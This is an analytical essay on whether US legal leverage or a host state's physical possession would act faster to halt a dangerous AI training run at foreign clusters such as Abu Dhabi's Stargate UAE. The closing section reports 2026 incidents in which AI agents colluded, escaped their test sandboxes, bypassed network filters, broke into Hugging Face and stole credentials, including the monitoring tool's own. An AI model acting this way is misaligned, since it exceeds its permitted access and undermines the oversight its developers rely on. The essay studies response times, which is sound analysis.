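# How the speed of an AI crisis shifts the balance between legal leverage and physical possession of a cluster

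## Who controls a frontier AI cluster built in another country?

A frontier AI cluster is a group of linked AI chips large enough to train the most capable models of its time. Most of the companies that can fill one are American, but some of the sites they have planned since 2025 are abroad and use land and power owned by foreign state-backed companies. No single party has full control of such a site. The United States has legal power over the firms that supply and run the machines, while the country where the cluster is located (the host state) has physical possession of the building. If a government believed that a computation there had to stop, much would depend on which of these powers took effect sooner.

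### What happens during a training run

A trained AI model is made up of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets these weights. They start at random values or are copied from an earlier model. The program then feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A training run repeats these steps continuously with new batches, for weeks to months in the case of a frontier model. The whole model doesn't fit on one chip, so thousands of chips each hold a piece of it and exchange results at every step over a very fast network, which is why builders pack them close together.

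An engineer can start a run without being near the chips. The engineer submits a job to the cluster's management software, naming the code, the data and the number of chips, and the software reserves the machines and launches the program on all of them. The engineer can stop the job the same way, from California or Abu Dhabi, as long as the network link is up and the login still works.

The program periodically writes a checkpoint to storage. A checkpoint is a copy of the unfinished run, containing the weights so far, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its next adjustments, and a marker for how far through the data it has got. Big clusters need checkpoints because their hardware fails so often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unplanned. The cluster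 still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. After an interruption, the job reloads the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since.

Stopping a training run is routine. Cutting the power destroys only the work since the last save, perhaps minutes or hours of it. Anyone who has the checkpoint, the training code and enough chips can resume the run on the same cluster or another one. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A full checkpoint, which also includes the data the training algorithm needs to resume, takes up around 14 terabytes and fits on one large server drive. An unfinished model may also be usable, since the weights in a late checkpoint already reflect most of the training.

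If a government believes that a training run must be halted before it finishes, a command or a power switch can halt it. Preventing anyone from resuming the run requires finding and erasing every copy of its checkpoints, or keeping them encrypted with keys that those who might resume it cannot get.

### Law, software and the building

There are three forms of control over a cluster. Legal leverage is the power to change behaviour through licences, sanctions, court orders and orders to firms under a government's jurisdiction. It stops a machine only if a person or company obeys. Operational control is the ability to start, stop or alter jobs through the management software, on site or remotely. It belongs to the operator, the company that runs the machines day to day, which may not own them. Physical possession is armed or police control of the building, its power supply and its network links.

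The table shows the usual arrangement when an American firm operates a site that a state-backed company owns abroad.

| Form of control | What its holder can do | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal leverage | Forbid sales, freeze assets, give companies binding orders | The US government, over the operator and the chip suppliers; the host state, over the site's owner |
| Operational control | Start, pause, alter or delete jobs | The American operator |
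| Physical possession | Enter the building, cut power or network links, remove disks | The host state, whose police and army can back or override the owner's guards |

The distinctions are less necessary when a company runs its own cluster in its own country, because one state can reach everything in the right-hand column. They start to matter when the parties are in dispute, and some writers fear that a host country might then seize the cluster.

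### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The running example is the campus that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. People often confuse its two names, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The UAE-US AI Campus is the whole development, which covers some 26 square kilometres and could eventually hold 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres. Stargate UAE is only the first phase, a 1 GW cluster of which 200 megawatts (MW) are due before the rest. Builders quote electrical power because it limits how many chips a site can run. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 200 MW would supply about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 5 GW about 2.5 million.

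G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate under the May 2025 plan. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who is also the president's brother, controls G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In May 2025, Reuters described a preliminary agreement that would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and 80% to American companies. The table above applies to the American companies' share. For G42's share, operational control is also in Abu Dhabi, which leaves Washington with its legal leverage over G42 and the firms that sell to it.

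The host also controls the electricity. The National reports that state-backed Emirati companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together, and two of them, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically to supply data centres. This makes it faster to build in the UAE, but it also means that the government that could send police to the site has influence over the companies that power it.

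The UAE, in turn, depends heavily on the United States for nearly everything inside the building. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the chips are American and licensed, that much of the software comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and that rival chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, so some Emirati-run computing is already within direct reach of American courts. The Emirati state fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though it is unclear how much influence that brings.

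Construction of Stargate UAE has moved quickly, but it would be premature to treat the site as a working frontier cluster. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock market that the structures for the first 200 MW were up (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August an executive at Khazna, the Emirati firm building the data centres, said that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed, that installation was under way inside, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). All three speakers represent parties with an interest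 in the project. In late October, The National still described the first 200 MW as expected this year and said it was unclear how far the phase had progressed.

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE now intended to spread the planned 5 GW over several smaller sites, put facilities underground, and protect them with air defences and backup systems for electricity and cooling. Work on the first phase continues. Since large training runs work best when the chips sit close together, the redesign could leave the country with a great deal of computing power but fewer places suited to a frontier training run.

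It is also unclear how much training the campus will do. The ambassador spoke of infrastructure that could "serve roughly half the world's population", which sounds more like inference, or running finished models for users. An inference site would still be a concern, because the same chips can generally also train models, and a site that serves a model has to hold a copy of its weights.

### What an export licence reaches

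Most American legal leverage over the site begins with export control. An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, to send controlled hardware, software or technical know-how to a particular recipient abroad. Even after an item leaves the United States, shipping it on to another foreign country or transferring it to a new user in the same country can need permission. Until the summer of 2026, even Microsoft and OpenAI needed licences for their planned Emirati data centres. Hindustan Times reports that the licensing process could take months and often ran late. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, on conditions that its announcement described only as rigorous security and reporting requirements.

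*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, removed the licence requirement for advanced chips bound for the UAE when the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 are also listed, but their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application.

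The rule does not define a US company. A Hindustan Times article cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that G42 plans to become one, with American investors as majority owners. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep the present status than to restructure G42 for this purpose. A real change of ownership would add to American legal leverage because US regulators could give orders to a parent company, but it would not change who guards the site.

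The published conditions cover who receives the chips and, through other parts of the export regulations, certain forbidden uses and users. The July rule does not require an approved company to halt a training run if the US government asks, though private contracts or unpublished government assurances may.

Saudi Arabia is also gaining access to US AI chips, but it is behind the UAE. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, received an authorisation of the same size as G42's in November 2025, and xAI has announced plans for a 500 MW data centre with it. The July change did not apply to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences for its chips. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status.

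Washington could withdraw its permission by revoking a licence or removing a company from the approved list. On paper this can be quick, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual public notice and delay; the July rule took effect four days before its formal publication. Nvidia would have to stop shipping new chips to the company. Depending on how BIS worded the order, American firms could also have to stop providing replacement parts, software updates and technical support. The legal order would not stop the chips already installed from working.

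The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended its controls to some chips that are already installed. Its rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed on which an Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 H100s would reach it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that installed chips can require a new authorisation if their capacity is later rented to such companies.

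This closes part of the gap, but only for one kind of misuse, because it is triggered by the customer's nationality. It would not cover a run that G42 or an Emirati ministry carried out for its own purposes, however dangerous. Data centres that were already serving customers whose nationality triggers the requirement must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", which would affect later shipments but leave the existing machines running.

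US export law has weakened for the model weights a training run produces, as opposed to the chips, and the weights are what a host state would most want to keep. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category specifically for the weights of advanced models. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November it formally removed the category, as both Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) note.

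## What is the argument about speed, and who has made it?

The fear that a host state might take over a frontier cluster is older than the Abu Dhabi campus. The best-known version is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 series of essays on how soon AI might overtake human experts. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling systems smarter than people. When the essays came out, he was launching an investment firm based on the same forecast, so he had a financial interest in fast progress, though it also worried him.

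Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher, which is roughly what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). A company could then run hundreds of millions of copies to improve AI, making a decade of progress in methods in about a year. If that happens, the location of the computers during that year matters a great deal. He wanted them in the United States or a close democratic ally.

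Aschenbrenner gives three reasons for keeping AI clusters out of Middle Eastern dictatorships. Physical access makes it easier to steal the weights. A ruler might go as far as "physically seizing the datacenters" to build and run AGI himself when the race "gets hot". And even without doing either, a ruler could get his way by threatening to. Aschenbrenner had in mind the 1970s, when the United States came to regret its dependence on Middle Eastern oil.

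He is much less worried about chip factories abroad. He writes that having them there is like having uranium deposits abroad, while having the AGI data centre abroad is like building and storing the warheads there. He doesn't explain the difference, but a natural reading is that it's about time. A country that seizes a uranium mine still has to enrich the ore and design a bomb, which takes years and gives everyone else a chance to respond, while a stored warhead is already finished. Similarly, a country that seized a chip factory would still have to make the chips and build a cluster with them, but a working cluster is ready to use.

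The comparison works better for time than for place. The United States has stored warheads in allied countries for decades, under American guard and with coded locks. A seized cluster might also be locked, for example by encryption keys and logins that the new holder lacks, and Aschenbrenner's warning depends on these not delaying the holder for long.

### Three to one

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released alongside the essays, Aschenbrenner supposed that Middle Eastern dictatorships host 25% of the computing power and then seize it. The United States and its companies would keep 75%, a ratio of 3:1. The ratio would be 9:1 if the dictatorships seized 10%, and 3:2 if they seized 40%. Aschenbrenner did not estimate what share the Gulf would really have.

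Aschenbrenner thinks a three-to-one advantage in chips is not a comfortable lead, and his growth rates help to show why. He estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, and that better algorithms contribute the same again. At those rates, a threefold advantage in chips equals a little under a year of hardware growth, or a little under six months of hardware and algorithmic growth combined. In the intelligence explosion he describes, with five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year, it equals about five weeks of progress. He did not do this conversion himself. It assumes that both sides have the same algorithms and that the smaller one can keep up the same pace of research on a third of the chips, which it probably couldn't.

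Patel asked why the ratio should matter at all. If the important thing is to have enough computers to run 100 million AI researchers, a country either has enough or it doesn't, however many the other side has. Aschenbrenner answered that 33 million extremely smart scientists could still do a lot, and might be enough to develop new biological weapons. (His 33 million is a third of Patel's 100 million, so he was treating 100 million as the American fleet after the seizure. If it had been the total beforehand, the seizing states would get 25 million.)

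Even if this answer is right, much of Patel's point holds. If 33 million artificial scientists are enough to design a catastrophic weapon, a threefold American advantage doesn't prevent it. The advantage still matters in a race, where the aim is to stay ahead, but Patel's threshold matters for weapons, and it may leave much less time. A state catching up in a race needs weeks or months of computing, but one that has seized both the cluster and the weights of a finished model can skip training and start running copies as soon as the machines work.

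Aschenbrenner mostly discusses time in months. He considers it most dangerous if the United States and China are "months apart", and he describes a three-month lead as too small to allow any caution. He says a larger lead might let American developers spend six months making their systems safe. When he discusses seizure, he doesn't say how many days a government would have to react.

In the interview, Patel suggested that a Gulf state eager for the newest models might already have the upper hand. Aschenbrenner replied that the UAE wasn't competitive on its own because it had no leading AI company and was subject to export controls on Nvidia's chips. That was a good answer in 2024 about a country with few chips, but it is weaker for a country that has already received them.

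### What critics and defenders said about the Gulf deals

Others had begun to worry about the same sites by late 2024, though usually about less dramatic scenarios. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the AI news site Transformer that the more computing power lies outside a country, the less that country can influence whether people use it responsibly. He also said that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft abroad. Yusuf Mahmood of the research institute RAND expected that securing model weights abroad would be "significantly harder".

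The article describes export controls as the one tool the United States could use to maintain its authority. The controls were working at the time, in that Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship some of the components for its deal with G42. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, hoped to build on this with a "chips-for-peace" arrangement, in which countries would get chips in return for accepting conditions. All of this concerns what Washington can ask for before a shipment, and none of it covers what Washington could do about a run in progress on chips that had already arrived.

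The Gulf deals of May 2025 made the question more concrete, although Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration hadn't disclosed many of the crucial details. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the public information for ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*. He understood the administration to believe that American companies would control the computing power indefinitely, but he doubted it. He wrote that the hosts could at least cut off the electricity whenever they liked, and that nobody outside the talks knew what would happen if they turned against the United States or threatened to.

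He compared the deal to a bank loan so large that a default would be the bank's problem. He would accept it only if the chips stayed under American physical control, among other conditions. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, was harsher. He said that if Washington insisted on selling chips to the UAE, it should "at the very least give American hyperscalers [the big cloud companies] the off-switch". The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked who would have the final say and who could pull the plug. Cowen supposed that as president he would make the deals anyway, but he had little confidence in anyone's judgment of them, including his own.

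Mowshowitz, one of the critics, worried that the host could switch off a cluster that Americans wanted to keep running. But in a crisis over a dangerous run, a government would want the host to be able to cut the power, provided that the host agreed about the danger.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis defended the deals in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). Dylan Patel, the lead author, is not the podcaster. The firm expected the deals to bring money and electricity to American AI companies and to tie the Gulf more closely to American technology. The main risks it named were that chips might end up in China and that malicious customers might rent them. It also mentioned the theft of weights, but not a takeover by the host.

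They found the risk of smuggling overstated, partly because they expected American cloud companies, or firms closely linked to them, to operate most of the machines. They describe the non-American share as tiny. G42's 20% may be small commercially, but at 100,000 chips a year it would fill the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, and G42 would not have to seize those chips from anyone.

Some of the safeguards Patel and colleagues propose would give defenders more time. They want operators to monitor and limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits per second, copying them out takes about two days, and someone might notice in that time. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the drives out of the building. The SemiAnalysis team similarly admits that anyone with physical access to a chip can easily trick the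 software that reports its location to Nvidia, so the team wants inspectors to visit.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* makes the more ambitious case for American leverage. Because only the United States can supply advanced chips in large numbers, it could require the Gulf states to cut back their investments in Chinese AI companies and replace Chinese cloud services in return for continued access. Both states plan to buy chips for years, so the threat of withholding the next shipment could plausibly persuade them. This strategy suits negotiations without an urgent deadline. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, also treats access to computing power as an instrument of American power in the Gulf but calls the leverage "fragile" without enforceable compliance.

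That leverage shrank with the July 2026 rule for approved buyers in the UAE. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* describes the rule as removing all restrictions on selling advanced chips to the Emirati government, and concludes that Washington will lose influence over how Emiratis use any powerful models in the UAE. "All" is an overstatement for the companies, since G42's approval is only temporary. But the article seems right that Washington's influence will shrink, because a government that has already approved the next shipment has to make a new decision to withdraw something before it can apply pressure.

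Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) comes closest to making speed the issue. Spies have targeted telecommunications and data infrastructure abroad for decades, but the authors think frontier data centres are different because so much value sits in one facility, and because losing access to it could so quickly become a strategic disadvantage. They also expect that host states could use their leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. But they don't say how quickly, or compare it with the speed of any American response. The paper is the first of a series, and the authors say they still have to specify the time horizon of each risk, among other things. Google.org, the philanthropic arm of a company on the UAE's approved list, helps to fund the project.

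### Putting the argument together

None of these writers sets a crisis that lasts days against leverage that takes weeks. They supply the premises, sometimes while making a different point, and the full timing argument is a reconstruction:

1. Some dangerous runs would pass the point where stopping them helps within days of the first detectable sign.
2. Revoking licences and imposing sanctions take weeks or months to change what happens inside a data centre.
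3. Whoever physically holds the site can halt the machines within hours, or can keep other people from halting them.
4. The host state may not want to halt them when Washington asks.
5. Therefore, if the crisis is fast and the host is unwilling, American legal leverage comes too late, even if it would have worked eventually.

The critics give most support to the third and fourth premises. Mowshowitz states that the host could cut the power at any time, and Aschenbrenner states that it might want the cluster for itself. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the governments of the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim jurisdiction over the same data centre, and that claiming jurisdiction doesn't necessarily give a government control.

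The writers give weaker support for the first two premises, both of which can be tested against evidence. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would make months matter enormously, but a year of very fast progress doesn't imply that any particular run becomes unstoppable within ten days. On the second premise, the critics often describe American leverage as unreliable, which doesn't mean that it is slow.

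The argument then comes down to an inequality. Leverage works only if

detection + decision + order + time to effect < time to harm

where everything is in days and the clock starts at the first detectable sign of the dangerous run. Detection is the delay before someone in the responding government notices the sign and understands it. Decision is the time officials take to agree on a response, and order is the time they need to draft and issue it. Time to effect runs from then until the activity at the site actually stops or shrinks. Time to harm is how long the government has before stopping the run no longer helps.

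Each of the terms on the left can go badly. Pilz's point about intelligence abroad concerns detection. ChinaTalk cites a 2022 interview in which Kevin Wolf, a former senior official in charge of export controls, said that the Commerce Department had two people in China to carry out site visits. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, suggested that an auditor could check on the Gulf's chips by visiting and counting the server racks. That might show whether the chips are still there, but not what they are computing. Schneider worried about decisions, and asked what would happen when an official tried to stop a suspicious shipment and the Gulf ruler telephoned Trump.

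### A ten-day crisis and a two-hundred-day crisis

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the inequality behaves. Suppose detection takes 3 days, the decision 4 and the order 1, so 8 days pass before anyone outside the government has to act. The table compares three responses. In the first, sanctions or the loss of licences persuade the people running the cluster to stop after 60 days.

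| Response | Time to effect | Total | If harm comes on day 10 | If harm comes on day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke licences or impose sanctions | 60 days | 68 days | 58 days late | 132 days to spare |
| Order an American operator to stop the job remotely | 1 day | 9 days | 1 day to spare | 191 days to spare |
| Ask a willing host to cut the power | under 1 day | about 8 days | about 2 days to spare | about 192 days to spare |

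In the 200-day crisis, all three responses work, and Washington could try sanctions first while keeping the other two in reserve. In the 10-day crisis, any response that takes more than 2 days to have an effect fails, so the outcome depends on which one Washington chooses.

The second row shows that some legal instruments work faster than others. Sanctions work by raising the target's costs until it gives in. An order to an American company that controls the management software can work almost as quickly as a power switch, if the company obeys and the network link stays up. Anyone who says that "American law" is too slow for an AI crisis should therefore say which legal instrument they mean. The host can block the fast option by cutting the network link or taking over the control room, which leaves only the slow instruments.

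Possession shortens only the last term. If detection takes 6 days instead of 3, even the willing host gets the request on day 11, a day late. The request also comes too late if the government spends a week arguing about whether the run is dangerous. In a very fast crisis, much of the available time would go to noticing the danger and deciding what to do, and having soldiers at the site doesn't help with either.

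The inequality also slightly understates the value of leverage, because it treats a response as worthless if it arrives after the deadline. A government that was too late to stop one dangerous run might still want to prevent the next, and cutting off replacement chips would help. The threat of punishment might also deter a host from acting in the first place, even if the punishment would come after the harm.

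The 60-day figure also holds only if the pressure works at all. The chips on site keep running without a licence. If the host would rather endure the sanctions than stop, there is no limit to how long the pressure could take to work. The 200-day crisis then ends as badly as the 10-day one, so speed would not explain the failure.

### Seizing a cluster and refusing to stop one

The warnings do not clearly distinguish between a host seizing a cluster to run its own project and a host refusing to stop a run already under way, though the two situations would play out over quite different timescales.

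Aschenbrenner describes a seizure of the cluster by its host. The American operator would know within hours, because it would lose access or its staff would be escorted out of the building. Before the host could use the cluster, it would need engineers who can operate the machines, a way around the old logins, and training code and data. Training a new frontier model would then take weeks to months.

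In another example with invented numbers, the host takes 14 days to get the cluster running under its own management and 60 days to train the model, so the harm comes on day 74. Washington notices at once and takes the same 5 days to decide and issue an order, and the sanctions take 60 days to work. They would therefore take effect on day 65, 9 days before the harm, whereas in the 10-day crisis they came far too late. A seizure for training may be the less urgent of the two situations, even though it looks more alarming.

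The timing changes if a finished model is on site and the host can access its weights. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, the host steals the weights and seizes the machines to run them on. The host no longer needs the 60 days of training, so harm may begin on day 14, and the same sanctions come 51 days too late. In the timing argument, where a company stores its weights can therefore matter more than where it trains.

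A refusal is different because the machines, staff and code are already working together, and the run may be nearly finished by the time anyone abroad grows suspicious. The host only has to say no, or say that it is looking into the matter. There are no soldiers to see, and the data centre uses about as much electricity as it did the week before, so detection is likely to be slow just when little time remains.

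If an American company is running the job, the United States can order the company to stop, and the host would have to intervene physically to keep the run going, which turns the refusal into a seizure. The host can refuse without seizing anything only if the United States can't command the operator. At the Abu Dhabi campus, that means G42's share of the chips or a cluster belonging to an Emirati ministry. Much of the public argument has been about whether the UAE might seize the American companies' 80% of the chips, but the 20% it gets openly may be the harder problem when a run has to stop within days.

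When Mowshowitz mentioned the power supply, he had a third situation in mind, in which the host interrupts a legitimate American run to get a concession and the United States wants the computing to continue. A company could lose its lead in a long interruption unless it has a checkpoint and a spare cluster elsewhere. Fast legal leverage would be useful here too, though the harm is delay rather than an unstoppable system.

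### The host has to be unwilling

A host that shares Washington's fear can shut the whole site down within hours, without asking the operator or going to court. It can also send people in to secure the drives. The host's physical possession then helps everyone, and it doesn't matter that sanctions take 60 days to have an effect. The timing argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, that the host may refuse, and its weight depends on how likely one thinks a refusal is.

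There are reasons to expect the UAE to cooperate. American forces have bases in the country, as Patel and colleagues point out in their defence of the deals. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* mentions speculation that Gulf governments committed to American AI technology partly to secure Washington's support for their defence. A state that relies on the United States against Iranian missiles has a lot to lose by refusing an urgent request about one computing job. Unlike sanctions, this incentive operates before anyone issues an order.

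There are also reasons to expect trouble even from a host acting in good faith. It might not believe that the run is dangerous. The evidence could be classified or consist of a few odd test results that experts dispute. The request would also come from a country whose own companies would profit if a competitor's run stopped. If the run belonged to the host's national champion, officials there would suspect that Washington was protecting its lead. Aschenbrenner's essays would not reassure them, since he argues openly for keeping AGI in American hands.

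In a fast crisis, a host government that hesitates can have the same effect as one that refuses. In the 10-day example, a willing host stops the run with about 2 days to spare. If it asks for three days to have its own experts look at the evidence, the run stops on day 11, which is too late. A sensible government might well ask for that time before switching off a project worth billions of dollars. The same delay would hardly matter in a 200-day crisis.

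This seems to be the strongest form of the fourth premise, and it is more modest than Aschenbrenner's warning about "capricious" rulers. The timing argument requires only that a second government has to be convinced, which takes time.

### Breakout time

Nuclear diplomats faced a similar inequality and found a way to increase its right-hand side. A country's breakout time is how long it would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one. Turning the uranium into a working weapon takes longer. When Iran and six world powers negotiated their 2015 agreement, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to notice a violation and governments could respond with sanctions or, eventually, force.

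The negotiators achieved this by limiting how many centrifuges Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could keep, and inspectors monitored both. The limits slowed Iran's potential path to a bomb enough that sanctions and other existing tools had a chance of working in time, even though those tools were no faster than before. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and estimates of its breakout time eventually fell to weeks or less.

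Fist's phrase "chips-for-peace" echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and one could design a chip agreement in the same way. Limiting the size of any single cluster would be the closest equivalent to limiting centrifuges. A run that takes 60 days on 100,000 chips would take about 600 days on 10,000, if the smaller cluster is equally efficient. Keeping the weights of the most capable models out of the host country would also lengthen the time to harm, because the host could not use them to skip training. Continuous monitoring of large jobs would shorten the time to detection, and a commitment to pause first and argue later would shorten the time to a decision. The published conditions for chips in the UAE do not set a period for such a response.

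The comparison has limits, and they mostly make the AI case harder. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. Nobody can therefore calculate how long the buffer is. A checkpoint, unlike uranium, can also be copied, so a host that obtained one from somewhere else could begin near the end of a training run.

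The amount of computing needed also falls as algorithms improve, which has no good parallel in enrichment. Aschenbrenner estimates that it falls by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the 600-day run on 10,000 chips would take about 190 days a year later and 60 days the year after that, even if no new chips entered the country. His estimate may be too high or too low, but if the true rate is close to it, negotiators who wanted to preserve a response period would have to keep lowering the limit on chips, and the host would have to keep agreeing to give up chips it had already bought.

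## How many days would there be to stop a dangerous run?

There is no public record of a government trying to stop a dangerous run in another country. The nearest evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools, step by step, to carry out a task) escaped the environments their developers had built to contain them. No state refused to halt these agents, and in the best-documented case OpenAI could stop its own with a command, without anyone's permission. We can therefore learn little from these incidents about stopping a run hosted abroad, but they do provide real figures for how long people take to notice and understand a problem.

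### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents got around this through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

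OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives times to the minute. The agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July. At 04:38 on 11 July they extracted the first confirmed secrets from one of Hugging Face's working servers, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The attack continued until 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and starts on 9 July, two days before the agents extracted the first confirmed secrets.

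11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion early the next week and announced it on Thursday 16 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but that it didn't know which model was responsible. Hugging Face could remove the attacker from its own servers but couldn't ask anyone to switch the agents off.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the leak to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after the first secrets leaked, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. A government that saw the damage first would also have to work out which cluster was responsible before it could ask a host state to cut the power.

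Hugging Face used AI to read the attack logs and finished in hours much of the analysis that would usually take days. But safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Government investigators might lose time to the same obstacle unless they had prepared a model in advance.

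OpenAI discovered the problem in a different way. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory, which at the time seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Although this response came the same day, during those hours agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of one of the machines underneath their test environment.

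### Seeing a sign and understanding it

OpenAI missed several warning signs before the alert of 19 July and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

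A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. This time responders discovered the agents' administrator access, took the program offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The leaders responsible for incident response had still not realized that the agents were working together.

Two other incidents from 2026 have less detailed timelines. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. The access came to light in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a DNS filter, which controls what internet addresses a machine can look up, and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports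 that OpenAI stopped the run. The company had disclosed this by 25 September, so stopping took at most five days, possibly far less.

The table separates the time before anyone recognised the problem from the time people then took to respond. The three OpenAI rows cover the same incident, timed from different starting points.

| Clock starts | Until recognition | From recognition to response | Share of the delay before recognition |
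|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: OpenAI's tool notices network scanning | about 22 days | 5.6 hours, until OpenAI began stopping the tests | 99% |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours | 98% |
| 11 July: first secrets leave Hugging Face | 8.3 days | 5.6 hours | 97% |
| 18 June: agent enters the Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days, until the Australian government received notice | 52% to 88% |

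The Medicare row ends with a notification instead of a shutdown, so its last two columns aren't strictly comparable with those in the other rows. The first row leaves out the partial response of 5 July. But in every row, most of the time passed before anyone understood what was happening.

The 27 June row is the most worrying for the timing argument. OpenAI's staff had a warning sign, knew which test it came from and could have stopped the test with a command, but they didn't think the sign was serious enough. That could count as slow detection or as a bad decision, since the earlier sum has a term for each. Neither legal leverage nor physical possession would have saved any of those 22 days.

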